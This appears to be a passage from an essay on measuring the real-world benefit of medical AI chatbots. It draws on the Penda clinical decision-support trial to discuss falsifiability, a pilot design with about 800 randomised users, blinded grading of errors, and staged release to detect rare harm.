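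The tool also worked from a clinician's notes, which often included measurements and test results, and Penda could coach clinicians who ignored it. A chatbot's developer can't supply such notes or coach the public. Clinicians' training may also have protected patients from bad advice, in which case r would be lower among the public. The Penda results are therefore no basis for expecting gains of the same size when people use a chatbot at home.

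### Results that would count against the procedure

When one study measures all four numbers, the formula is true by definition. Its forecasts can still be wrong if numbers taken from benchmarks and pilots don't hold after release. Researchers could test this by writing down forecasts for several products before their trials begin. If the forecasts regularly missed by more than chance would explain, or if benchmark scores alone better predicted how the products ranked by benefit, there would be good reason to abandon the procedure.

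It would also be weaker if changing one number changed another. A bolder recommendation might raise u but also persuade more people to accept wrong answers, which lowers r. In the example, the gain would still be 11 points even if r fell to 0, but the margin would be smaller for a model with a lower c.

The Penda trial leaves open whether right decisions improve people's lives. If a trial with 139,000 patients found better decisions but no fewer treatment failures, the right decisions that the formula predicts would matter less than they seem to.

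### What a small pilot should measure

A developer can first run the model silently on real cases, as Penda did for the clinicians without the tool. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash et al., 2025) describes a related plan to record and transcribe consultations between community health workers and patients in Rwanda. Silent use gives an estimate of c without exposing anyone to bad advice, but it can't measure u.

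The pilot needs users for this, and about 800 would be enough for a first estimate, with half randomly assigned to use the model and half to use their usual means. The researchers should record whether a correct answer appeared in each conversation and what the person finally decided. This gives all four numbers. The estimated benefit would be accurate to within about 7 points, which is enough to distinguish a gain of 14 points from no gain, but not to confirm a gain of 5.

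The pilot should also record why people did not adopt a correct answer. In the first month at Penda, the tool raised several red warnings about an infant with low oxygen, who died. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the warnings did not yet appear reliably. The software needs fixing if a warning never appears, but a warning that people read and reject may need a better explanation or may be wrong.

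Experts who don't know which group a participant was in should judge how serious each error was. The researchers should also time the task, report separate results for participants such as older people and weak readers, and bring everyone back a few weeks later to see whether they have improved or become careless.

As in the British trial, satisfaction would be a poor substitute for these measurements. In the 2025 Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. This may be because patients who wanted a drug were content to get one.

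A pilot of this size can't rule out rare harm. If none of the 400 people using the model comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130. A developer with millions of users should therefore release the model in stages and keep a comparison group for as long as possible.
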